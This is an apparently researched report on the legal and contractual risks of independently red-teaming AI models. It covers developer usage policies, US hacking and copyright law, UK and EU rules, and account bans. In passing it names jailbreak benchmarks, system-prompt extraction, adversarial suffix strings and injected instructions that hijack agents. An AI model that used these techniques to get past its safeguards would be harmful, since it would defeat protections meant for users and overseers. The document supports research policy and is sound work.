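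### How seven developers compared in 2024

These restrictions date back to at least March 2024, when Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. They found that the terms of popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney, prohibited much of the work that had exposed flaws in those systems. The table gives their main findings. "Safe harbor" here means a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research.

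| Developer and system | Public API | Access beyond outputs | Bug bounty | Safe harbor | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Some token scores | Yes | Security and some academic safety research | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | No | No | Security only | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Full weights | Yes | Security only | No |
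| Midjourney, Midjourney v6 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | Yes | No | No | None, but stress testing allowed | No |

Cohere's usage policy stated that "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks are allowable", though the company had no safe harbor. Testers had to report any harmful output immediately and could use it only to document the attack responsibly. So at least one company with a commercial API permitted adversarial testing in advance, on published conditions and without choosing the testers. Longpre and colleagues don't report how many people used that permission or whether anyone abused it.

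Anthropic's row has changed considerably. The company now sells API access to the public and runs a public bug bounty for its infrastructure and code, and its consumer terms mention an appeals process for suspended accounts. None of this permits an uninvited tester to jailbreak a model. Anthropic's legal promise still covers only security research, and the company reserves the sole right to decide who is acting in good faith.

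OpenAI still offers appeals, but its position on safety research is less clear than it was. In early 2024, after seeing a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. The current usage policy has no general exemption for academic safety work and bans safety testing that OpenAI didn't request. A researcher relying on the 2024 safe harbor should ask OpenAI in writing whether it still applies.

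The image generator Midjourney had no public API in 2024. Its terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, forbid customers from using automated tools to generate images, so a large study would have to be done by hand.

### Three studies under the current rules

Anthropic permits a bias audit in which the group writes 2,000 fictional job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and uses the API to have the model score them. The audit doesn't bypass any guardrails. Anthropic requires human review when its models help screen job candidates, but that rule protects real people who might be affected, and these applicants are fictional.

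OpenAI's terms probably permit the audit. The company allows customers to use its models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking", subject to its rules on training. The audit might still be an unsolicited safety test if bias counts as safety, but a 2023 OpenAI policy that Longpre and colleagues quote refers to "safety or bias problems", which suggests that the company distinguishes between the two. The group should keep the applicants fictional, since OpenAI separately restricts the evaluation of individuals by their personal traits.

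The terms are much clearer about a jailbreak benchmark, in which the group might, for example, wrap each of 500 harmful requests in ten known attacks and report how often each model complies. Anthropic forbids this without prior authorization. OpenAI forbids it under both of its bans, and its permission for benchmarking probably doesn't create an exception, because a general permission doesn't normally override a specific prohibition. These restrictions apply even if the attacks are already public or the group discards the answers.

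Most such benchmarks also include a baseline, in which the researchers send the harmful requests without any attack. It is unclear whether a plain request counts as bypassing a guardrail. If the model refuses, nothing has been bypassed, but Anthropic's example of "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" could be read to include a plain request. Many of the requests would also break other rules, such as those on weapons or malware.

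The third study tests whether a model helps people to harm themselves. Whether the terms allow this depends on what the testers write. If they pose as someone in despair and ask for methods, they risk breaking Anthropic's rule against promoting or facilitating self-harm, which gives "soliciting methods" as an example. A researcher who is checking for refusals could argue that she isn't promoting or facilitating self-harm, but it would be unwise to base a study on that argument when the policy explicitly lists what she plans to do.

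Anthropic's rules seem to allow tests in which the testers only describe distress and record whether the model suggests a helpline. OpenAI's self-harm rule covers only promoting or facilitating self-harm, but its rules as a whole probably don't allow these tests, because checking how a model responds to a suicidal user is safety testing by any normal definition.

| Study, run through the API | Anthropic | OpenAI |
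|---|---|---|
| Bias audit with fictional people | Permitted | Probably permitted |
| Jailbreak benchmark | Forbidden without authorization | Forbidden without an exception |
| Self-harm test that asks for methods | Forbidden on a literal reading | Forbidden as unsolicited testing |
| Self-harm test that only describes distress | Probably permitted | Probably forbidden |

The study of medical advice from the earlier sections falls between these cases. Its testers ask an ordinary question and then press the model when it hesitates. Anthropic's clause applies only to people who bypass guardrails "intentionally", so it does not cover a worried parent who asks three times, but it arguably covers a tester who sends the same three messages to get past the model's caution. The group could reduce the risk of breaking the terms by copying the way real parents ask and leaving out anything designed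 to defeat a safeguard, although the study would then miss failures that only a determined user would find.

### Why the wording is broad, and who decides

Developers have good reasons to write broad rules. People keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a list of forbidden techniques would soon be out of date. A general ban also lets a company act on a suspicious account without first proving what its owner meant to do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards alongside threats and weapons development among the uses the company may prohibit. OpenAI restricts training on its models' outputs because a model trained this way can acquire their capabilities without the safeguards.

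A company can also combine a broad ban with exceptions for people it has vetted. When OpenAI considers an exception, it looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Anthropic offers verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where adjusted safeguards have the clearest benefits. Some vetting seems reasonable for a test that could produce working malware.

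But neither usage policy includes a procedure for getting permission to run the self-harm study. OpenAI's only example of an exception concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Anthropic doesn't explain in its jailbreak clause whom to ask, how long an answer takes or what would justify a refusal, though its help centre, *Safeguards*, lists a page on exceptions to the policy. In practice, a researcher needs consent from the company whose model she wants to test, even though her findings may embarrass it.

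Longpre and colleagues object to this dependence more than to the bans themselves. They report that researchers had to either wait for access programs that might never reply or break the rules and hope to avoid punishment. Some chose milder attacks than the ones they thought mattered, and many started only after seeing what happened to the first researchers who tried. These observations came from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway, so they leave out anyone the rules deterred completely and may understate the effect.

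Stanford HAI goes further and attributes the companies' reluctance to a fear of exposing flaws in their products. The terms can't establish that motive, because a company without that fear would also want to stop strangers from extracting bomb recipes. The complaint about discretion holds whatever the motive. Cohere's 2024 wording suggests that a developer could address much of it by publishing the conditions under which anyone may test. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, offers them template wording that protects good-faith AI research even when it bypasses technical safeguards.

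Many researchers publish jailbreaks without permission. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but a company can stop tolerating such work without changing its policy. A cautious group will write to the developer before it starts, describing the models, accounts, methods and publication plans. It will also save dated copies of the rules, because they change; ConductAtlas has captured five versions of Anthropic's. However, the company will then know which account to watch, and if it refuses permission, the group can't later claim that it misunderstood the policy.

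## Legal risks of testing without permission

If the developer refuses permission for the jailbreak benchmark or never answers, and the university group runs it anyway, the group has broken a contract. It may also have broken one of two American statutes: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which bans breaking into computers, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

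A developer can sue over any of the three. Only a prosecutor can bring criminal charges, and breaking a contract is not a crime.

| | Civil exposure | Criminal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Damages for proven losses, or an order to stop | None |
| CFAA | Damages, usually only if the company lost at least $5,000 in a year | Up to one year in prison for a basic first offence; up to five if the offender acted for gain or to further another crime or tort, or took information worth over $5,000 |
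| Section 1201 | The company's losses, or $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention | Only for wilful violations for profit: up to five years and $500,000 for a first offence. Nonprofit educational institutions are exempt |

### Breach of contract

A company that sues a tester for breach of contract has to show that a contract existed, that the company met its own obligations, that the tester broke a term and that the company suffered a loss as a result. The first three are rarely in doubt. Courts usually enforce terms that a customer accepted by ticking a box, and a jailbreak benchmark clearly breaks both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms.

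The loss is harder to show, since the group paid the normal price for every token. The company could claim for the staff time it spent investigating the traffic. Its main harm would be bad publicity, and at least one court has refused to let a company recover damages for that through its terms of service. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts and reported on hate speech on the platform. X claimed breach of contract and sought compensation for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for what it had published, and X appealed.

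Testers who don't violate computer-crime law can still be liable for breaching a company's terms of use. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that hiQ Labs, which sold analyses of public LinkedIn profiles, probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by scraping them. A district judge then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

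Under the CFAA's main provision, a prosecutor or plaintiff must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorised access, and obtained information by doing so. A model's answers are information, so the dispute is about authorisation.

The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for police work. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to see the record, whatever his reason for looking. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either may or may not enter a particular area of a computer, such as a file or folder.

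Under that test, the jailbreak benchmark looks lawful because the developer has opened the model to paying customers and the group uses its own key. A jailbreak changes what the model writes, but it doesn't normally open a closed part of the developer's computer. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court had already considered researchers who wanted to create fake accounts on hiring sites to look for discrimination. It held that breaking the sites' terms would not be a crime under the CFAA.

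In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can limit access to a computer or whether contracts can too. If contracts can, a developer could argue that its ban on jailbreaking limits access. That argument looks weak, since such a ban restricts how customers use the model, not which parts of the computer they may enter.

The developer's legal case is stronger if the prompt gives the tester access to something that was closed to them. Getting a model to hand over another customer's files, or planting instructions that make a stranger's AI agent forward her email, is much closer to ordinary hacking than getting a model to write an insult. People who test agents should attack only accounts and data that they set up themselves. They should also avoid crashing the service or deleting anything on it, because the CFAA separately punishes intentional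 damage.

Returning after a ban is legally riskier than only breaking the usage policy. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court said that violating a website's terms did not by itself create liability. But Power Ventures kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held that it had no authorisation from then on. A tester who opens a new account after receiving such a letter is in a much weaker legal position than one who never heard from the developer.

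State law can be broader than the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. California's computer-crime statute punishes people who knowingly access a computer and, without permission, use its data. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the access need not be unauthorised. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court interpreted only the federal act, so its ruling doesn't settle claims under California's statute.

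### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy, which Longpre and colleagues quote, covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". They must also try to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety.

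A tester who tricks a model into leaking private data easily fits that definition. A model that gives lower scores to job applicants with foreign names has a serious fault, as does a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but few people would call either a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues had to extend the department's definition themselves to cover research on such faults.

HackerOne has asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy gave security researchers a lot of comfort but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026). Without further guidance, HackerOne wrote a framework under which companies promise not to sue.

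The gap is smaller than it looks for bias audits, because another part of the 2022 policy tells prosecutors that breaking a website's terms is not enough to justify a charge. One of the policy's examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, which is close to what the audit with 2,000 fictional applicants did. A tester who bypasses a safety filter to get harmful content faces more legal risk, because a prosecutor could argue that she bypassed a technical measure as well as breaking a rule.

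The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing under the CFAA, and the department can withdraw it.

### The copyright petition for AI research

Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with the authorisation of the system's owner or operator, so it is little help to someone testing a model on the developer's servers without permission.

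For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias, which the Copyright Office called Class 4. HackerOne, OpenPolicy, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics that included Longpre supported the idea and asked for a broader exemption. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) asks for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research, a term meant to cover discrimination and harmful content as well as security.

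The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) lists opponents of the proposed exemption for AI research, including representatives of app developers, copyright owners and the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The disc licensors said manufacturers were putting AI into players and televisions, so a loose exemption might help people copy films. The opponents' stronger argument was that terms of service were stopping the research, and the Copyright Office has no power to excuse anyone from a contract.

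The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely accepted that point in October 2024. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she thought the research was valuable and probably non-infringing, but she recommended denying the petition because section 1201 was not what prevented the research. The statute covers a measure only if people need to apply information or a process, such as a password, with the copyright owner's authority, to get access to the work. She then went through the barriers the researchers had described.

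- **Accounts.** A login does control access. But a tester who opens a new account, even after a ban, logs in with a valid password, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention.
- **Rate limits.** These require customers to refrain from doing something, so nobody has to apply any information to get in. Spacing out requests is closer to obeying a limit than to evading it, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
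- **Safety filters and training.** An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through without any special key. The system also processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, so the tester doesn't disable the safeguard as a technical measure. The Register thought that strings of apparently random text added to a prompt came closest to circumvention, but she doubted that even those qualified.

She was unsure whether users of a hosted service ever access the model as a copyrighted work, or whether copyright protects models at all.

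NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, supported the exemption. It agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. In its view, using a prompt to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers, would be circumvention if the developer had trained the model to keep those instructions secret. That seems the better view of this attack, because the tester obtains an existing text that the developer had tried to protect. The argument is much weaker when the model composes something new, as it would in the benchmark.

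Perlmutter also had practical objections. Past exemptions covered devices and works people already had lawful access to, but the proposed exemption would have covered uninvited use of someone else's servers, which costs the owner money. She also worried that granting it would imply that jailbreaking without an exemption was illegal.

The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register of Copyrights' recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, who stressed that denying the exemption was not a verdict on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law had supported the exemption, but its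 *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning good news because the Office said that common research techniques do not by themselves violate the statute.

But an official opinion is not as good as an exemption, because courts can disagree with it. If a judge treated each of the jailbreak benchmark's 5,000 prompts as an act of circumvention, statutory damages would range from $1 million to $12.5 million. Companies are also trying to use section 1201 against other automated uses. In December 2025, Google relied on it to sue SerpApi, which scrapes search results, for getting around a system that blocks bots.

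The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office plans to renew all but one of the existing exemptions, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The one it doesn't plan to renew concerns medical device repair, so the security research exemption should survive until October 2030. The Office has also grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, with the first comments due on December 7, 2026. Its summary doesn't list the classes, so it is unclear whether AI research is among them. Even a successful petition would not help someone who distributes a circumvention tool, because a separate part of section 1201 bans that and the Office cannot use these exemptions to lift the ban.

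### Tests that produce illegal images

A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a serious crime if it does. American federal law covers computer-generated images that look indistinguishable from a real child. Another federal statute covers obscene depictions of children, including drawings, even if the child depicted does not exist. Neither law makes an exception for research. Someone charged with possession has a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but researchers could not rely on it for a planned study.

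Constitutional law on obscene AI-generated images is not fully settled. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing such images at home but allowed a charge of producing them to proceed. That distinction would not help a red teamer, whose aim is to get the model to produce the image. The developer's consent would not protect her or the developer's own in-house testers, because a company can waive its own claims but not the criminal law.

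Testers can look for indirect evidence by checking whether a service refuses a request, without letting it generate anything, though they must then treat a failure to refuse as a proxy for the image itself. They can also search training data for known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints. A Stanford researcher did this in 2023 with a large public data set and left confirmation to a child-protection organisation. Neither method measures how often a determined user would succeed in generating such images.

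Britain has come closest to legislating for direct tests of whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. Under English law, a legitimate reason is a defence for possessing or showing such images but not for making them. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material. The amendment also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It would not protect a university group that ministers had not chosen. That restriction may be right for material this harmful, but it means that strictly independent testers would still be unable to check the results.

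### Britain and the European Union

Britain's general hacking law is less favourable to outside testers than the American one. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and it has no defence for research in the public interest. A developer could argue that a jailbreak is unauthorised because it consented only to use within its terms, but it is uncertain whether a British court would agree. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for security researchers.

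The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems is narrower, requiring member states to criminalise unauthorised access where the offender infringes a security measure, at least if the case is not minor. Its preamble adds that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. National laws differ. Since 2023 Belgium has let people look for security flaws without the owner's permission if they follow reporting rules, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists a Latvian consultation, closed in August, on a similar safe harbor. As in America, these protections are for finding security flaws, so they offer little protection to a study of bias or bad medical advice.

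### How real the threat is

Few legal threats against AI testers are documented, and there is no well-known case of a developer suing someone for good-faith red teaming. The closest examples are only loosely comparable. In February 2024, while defending itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, OpenAI accused the newspaper of having paid someone to "hack" its products, because the newspaper had used prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. OpenAI did not bring a hacking claim. Midjourney added a warning of "legal action" to its terms after the artist Reid Southen showed that its image generator could copy films, but the warning did not name him.

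In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had evaded the safeguards on its AI service, under both the CFAA and section 1201. It accused them of using stolen customer keys and selling the access. A researcher who uses her own key and doesn't sell access has little in common with those defendants, but the case shows that a company will use both statutes when it considers the conduct serious enough.

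The U.S. Copyright Office was sceptical that section 1201 was deterring researchers. It noted that they had published many jailbreak studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without apparent trouble, and that nobody had named a project abandoned because of section 1201. The Office didn't demand proof of a threatened lawsuit, but because it doubted that a claim would succeed, it wanted some objective reason for researchers to fear one.

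That is a reasonable standard for granting an exemption but a poor way to measure deterrence, since someone who dropped an idea after talking to a university lawyer has no paper to cite. NTIA was more willing to believe academics who said that the statute deterred them. There is also some evidence from ordinary security research. In a 2016 survey by a working group convened by NTIA, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The survey predates both *Van Buren* and ChatGPT, and it asked about disclosure, so it doesn't show how many AI studies the law prevents today.

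A university group that sends prompts from its own account is very unlikely to be prosecuted and unlikely to face a ruinous judgment. The legal uncertainty still matters because even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, and a student or hobbyist may have nobody to pay for a lawyer. Losing the account is much more likely. Midjourney repeatedly banned Southen and kept his subscription fees, but the U.S. Copyright Office found no evidence that the company had ever threatened him with a claim under section 1201.

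## How account bans happen and what they do to research

Closing an account takes a company far less effort than suing. Software can flag a tester's traffic, send warnings and cut off access, and the tester may not hear from a person until she appeals. OpenAI and Anthropic describe this process publicly, though neither reveals exactly what triggers it.

### From flag to ban

Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, which are copies of Claude prompted or retrained to spot particular violations. Several can run at once while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI combines classifiers with reasoning models, blocklists and user reports. Its staff may review what these systems flag, and they weigh the severity of the violation and the user's record before choosing a penalty, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*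 (2026).

A company can close an account immediately for the worst violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material. For most others, it keeps a tally. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and can close the accounts of repeat offenders. The system mostly counted violations, which a person had usually already confirmed.

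API customers face a similar process. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, according to its *Safety checks*. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Anthropic bases its API warnings on thresholds for a customer's entire account, so a laboratory's jailbreak study and its harmless projects are counted together.

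OpenAI has separate rules for the models it considers most capable of cyberattacks. It can suspend access to them while it reviews suspicious traffic, and customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends must contact support. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the system may sometimes flag legitimate security research. The suspension can cover the whole organisation unless the customer labels each user's requests with a "safety identifier", a code that lets OpenAI block only that user.

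Someone who loses an OpenAI account can appeal through a link in the notification email or an online form. OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible", and says elsewhere that it "may" give reasons for its decisions. Anthropic's users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and the company warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Both companies say they reverse bans they find to be mistaken. Neither company's instructions set a deadline for an answer, so a tester can't tell how long she will wait.

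### What the figures show

Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals every six months. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, almost eight times the number Anthropic reported for the previous half-year. The earliest row below comes from Anthropic's February report (2025), and the second from its August update.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
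|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The overturned bans in early 2026 amount to 0.4% of all bans. That figure is closer to a minimum error rate than an estimate, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans and Anthropic decided the appeals itself. The 11% success rate for appeals is no better as an estimate, because people who think they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. Anthropic also doesn't break the bans down by reason, and they include accounts opened from countries it doesn't serve, so outsiders can't tell how many bans were related to what users typed or how many affected researchers.

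OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has figures for government requests and child-safety reports but none for bans or appeals. The company publishes some data on complaints in separate files required by the EU's Digital Services Act. Those files cover only users in the EU, and they include ChatGPT but not the API. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so the suspension figures overstate how many people lost access.

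Better figures for ChatGPT may become available. The European Commission put it under the act's strictest rules on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). Researchers who work through the API will probably learn little from these figures.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can be very accurate and still flag mostly innocent people. The companies don't publish their own numbers, so suppose, for illustration, that one has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

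- Malicious accounts flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- Other accounts flagged: 0.001 × 9,999,000 = 9,999
- Malicious share of all flagged accounts: 950 / 10,949 = 8.7%

More than nine out of ten flagged accounts are harmless because harmless accounts far outnumber malicious ones. Even a detector that caught every attacker would raise the malicious share of flagged accounts only to 9.1%. For half of flagged accounts to be malicious, the company could wrongly flag only about one in every 10,500 harmless accounts.

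Human reviewers can correct many of these errors. If the detector flags a nurse for asking about overdoses, a reviewer can see from the rest of the conversation why she asked. Red teamers are harder to clear. Suppose 2,000 of the harmless accounts belong to red teamers and the detector flags half of them. If reviewers then clear every ordinary user but can't tell red teamers from attackers, they will have to treat the remaining 1,000 red teamers and 950 attackers the same way.

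Red teamers get flagged so often partly because they write the same kinds of prompts as attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of prompts that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, including ordinary requests to translate text or modify code. A tester's prompts are usually much more suspicious. When the model refuses, she rewords the request and tries again, which makes her look determined to get the answer.

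Sending more requests also produces more false flags. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, the 30,000 attempts in the medical-advice study would produce about 30 flags even if every question were harmless. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would need about eight years to send as many requests. A company that counts flags without adjusting for the number of requests will therefore treat researchers running a large study as repeat offenders.

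Many flags are correct because the tester did jailbreak the model without permission, and proving that she meant no harm doesn't change that. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells researchers who think they lost an account over safety work to appeal if they believe it was an error, but adds that they must still follow the usage policy.

### Documented cases

Reid Southen's dispute with Midjourney is the best-known case of a company banning someone over published tests. In late 2023, he posted images he had made with Midjourney that copied films. Midjourney retaliated the same day by suspending him, according to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who later wrote about the problem with him. More suspensions followed into 2024. Longpre and colleagues cite the case as an example of suspension without warning, justification or an opportunity to appeal. Southen co-wrote that paper, so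 both accounts come from him or people who have written with him, and Midjourney's reasons remain unclear.

Midjourney also banned another user, Tim Boucher, after he came across a way to make it produce nude images. He told the Daily Dot that he had been trying to depict a "dystopian resort", and that the company deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about his findings appeared. He asked for a refund, his past images and, under Canadian privacy law, the reason for the ban. When The Debrief published its story, Midjourney hadn't replied to him or to the publication's questions.

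The 2026 disputes over OpenAI's "cyber abuse" flags involve many more people, but most of the first-hand evidence is users' posts on OpenAI's own forum. Outsiders can't check what the users say.

- In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a member of a development team says that OpenAI deactivated the poster's account on June 21, 2026, after the team had scanned its own app for security holes. OpenAI rejected the appeal.
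- The author of *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* recruits security staff and blames the résumés of red-team applicants that the author had pasted into ChatGPT. The rejection used the same sentence that other users had quoted from theirs.
- A developer who had built a tool for exporting account records received only a warning, but neither the warning nor the appeal decision identified the prompt or the rule involved. OpenAI's staff replied in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* that clearer information was a useful suggestion and that they had no timeline for it.

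An undated post, *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, describes a case closer to red teaming. Its author, a doctoral candidate studying language model security, lost access to ChatGPT and the API over a cyber-abuse flag. The author says an OpenAI specialist wrote some hours later that the company had issued the warning incorrectly, but the account stayed locked and further emails went unanswered. A staff member then promised to look into it and moved the case to a private support ticket, so the outcome isn't public.

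OpenAI has admitted some errors. On June 5, 2026, it reported that a fault had "incorrectly suspended" some accounts, and it restored access the same day, according to a copy of its status updates in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). In the thread *Account Deactivated*, its staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated accounts, while users complained that OpenAI was denying their appeals without explanation. *April 27, 2026 Another wrongful ban!?* (2026) is a complaint about Google, describing a three-day wait for an answer about a second ban from its coding tool, Antigravity.

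These cases show that companies ban people by mistake and sometimes explain the bans badly. They are much weaker evidence about red teamers, since most of the 2026 complaints come from people who were building or securing their own software. Some of the posters may also have left out whatever got them banned.

### What a ban costs

The most obvious loss is money. The doctoral candidate's prepaid API credits were frozen along with the account. Researchers can also lose grants this way, because OpenAI won't move credits from its researcher program to a new account.

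A ban partway through an experiment can both weaken and bias its results. If the university group loses its account after 12,000 of its 30,000 attempts without having seen a failure, it can rule out only failure rates above about one in 4,000, not the one in 10,000 it had hoped for. The missing attempts are also unlikely to be a random sample. If the group runs its mildest questions first and its most aggressive ones trigger the ban, the results will make the model look safer than it is.

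A ban also stops unrelated work. The doctoral candidate reported losing more than two years of conversations, including code, research and private medical matters. Anthropic lets banned users of its consumer plans export their data, though it may restrict what they can take depending on the violation. A researcher who uses the same account for red-teaming, writing code and analysing earlier results loses those tools when she needs them to rescue the study.

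Sometimes a banned user's colleagues lose access too. According to *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, by alpinisme, about 70 people at an agricultural technology company found their Claude accounts suspended one Monday in April 2026. Reportedly, nobody had been warned, including the administrators, and the company was still waiting for a reply a day later. In March 2024 Midjourney banned everyone who worked for a rival, Stability AI, because it suspected one employee of scraping its images in bulk, according to a press report quoted by OSnews. A university that shares one account among its departments could lose access for all of them if one laboratory starts jailbreaking.

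### Do bans deter research?

Account bans very likely deter some testers. The caution that Longpre and colleagues describe also has drawbacks for other people. Testers may stick to text prompts when images or tool use might reveal worse problems, and findings shared only among friends are hard to reproduce and slow to reach the public.

The evidence is thin, though. It comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, and the paper doesn't report how many people took part or how many had changed their plans. The participants are well placed to describe the pressures of this work, but they also had an interest in the answer, since the paper argues for protecting researchers like them from bans. The paper can't show what share of worthwhile studies bans prevent.

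A better test would be to survey a defined group, such as everyone who submitted a paper on language models to a large conference, about both their abandoned and finished projects. The companies could help by reporting, from records they already hold, how many banned users said in their appeals that they were doing research and how many of those users got their accounts back.

### The case for fast automated bans

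Slow enforcement would also do harm. OpenAI describes catching a malware developer who had asked ChatGPT for one feature after another, including ways to steal passwords and avoid detection. Each exchange could improve the malware, so a week's delay for human review would have given the developer another week of help. Fortune's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts* (2026) reports a more recent case, from August, of bans used against organised misuse.

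People could not review every ban by hand. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans over the half-year come to about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would take 950,000 hours, or about 1,000 people working full time for those six months. Many of the accounts probably needed no careful thought, and waiting for a person to review each one would leave attackers active in the meantime.

This is a good argument for suspending accounts quickly, but a much weaker one for deciding appeals quickly or without giving reasons. A careful review gives no extra help to an attacker whose account is already suspended. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals would take about 100 full-time staff, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford. A temporary suspension, like the seven-day one OpenAI uses for cybersecurity, also harms an innocent tester far less than a permanent ban.

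Another reason bans may hurt testers more than attackers is that an attacker who loses access to one model can often switch to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. A tester who wants to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra gives dangerous medical advice needs access to that specific model.

### What a tester can do beforehand

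Unless developers promise not to ban good-faith researchers, the best protection is written authorisation, because testers can use it to rebut a claim that they broke the rules. OpenAI offers vetted users a route for cybersecurity work, called Daybreak, but only on systems they own or have permission to test. It doesn't authorise attacks on OpenAI's own safeguards, and approved users can still run into blocks. OpenAI also apologised for a verification error that led it to remove some users' access. Those users had to reapply, with no guarantee of getting it back.

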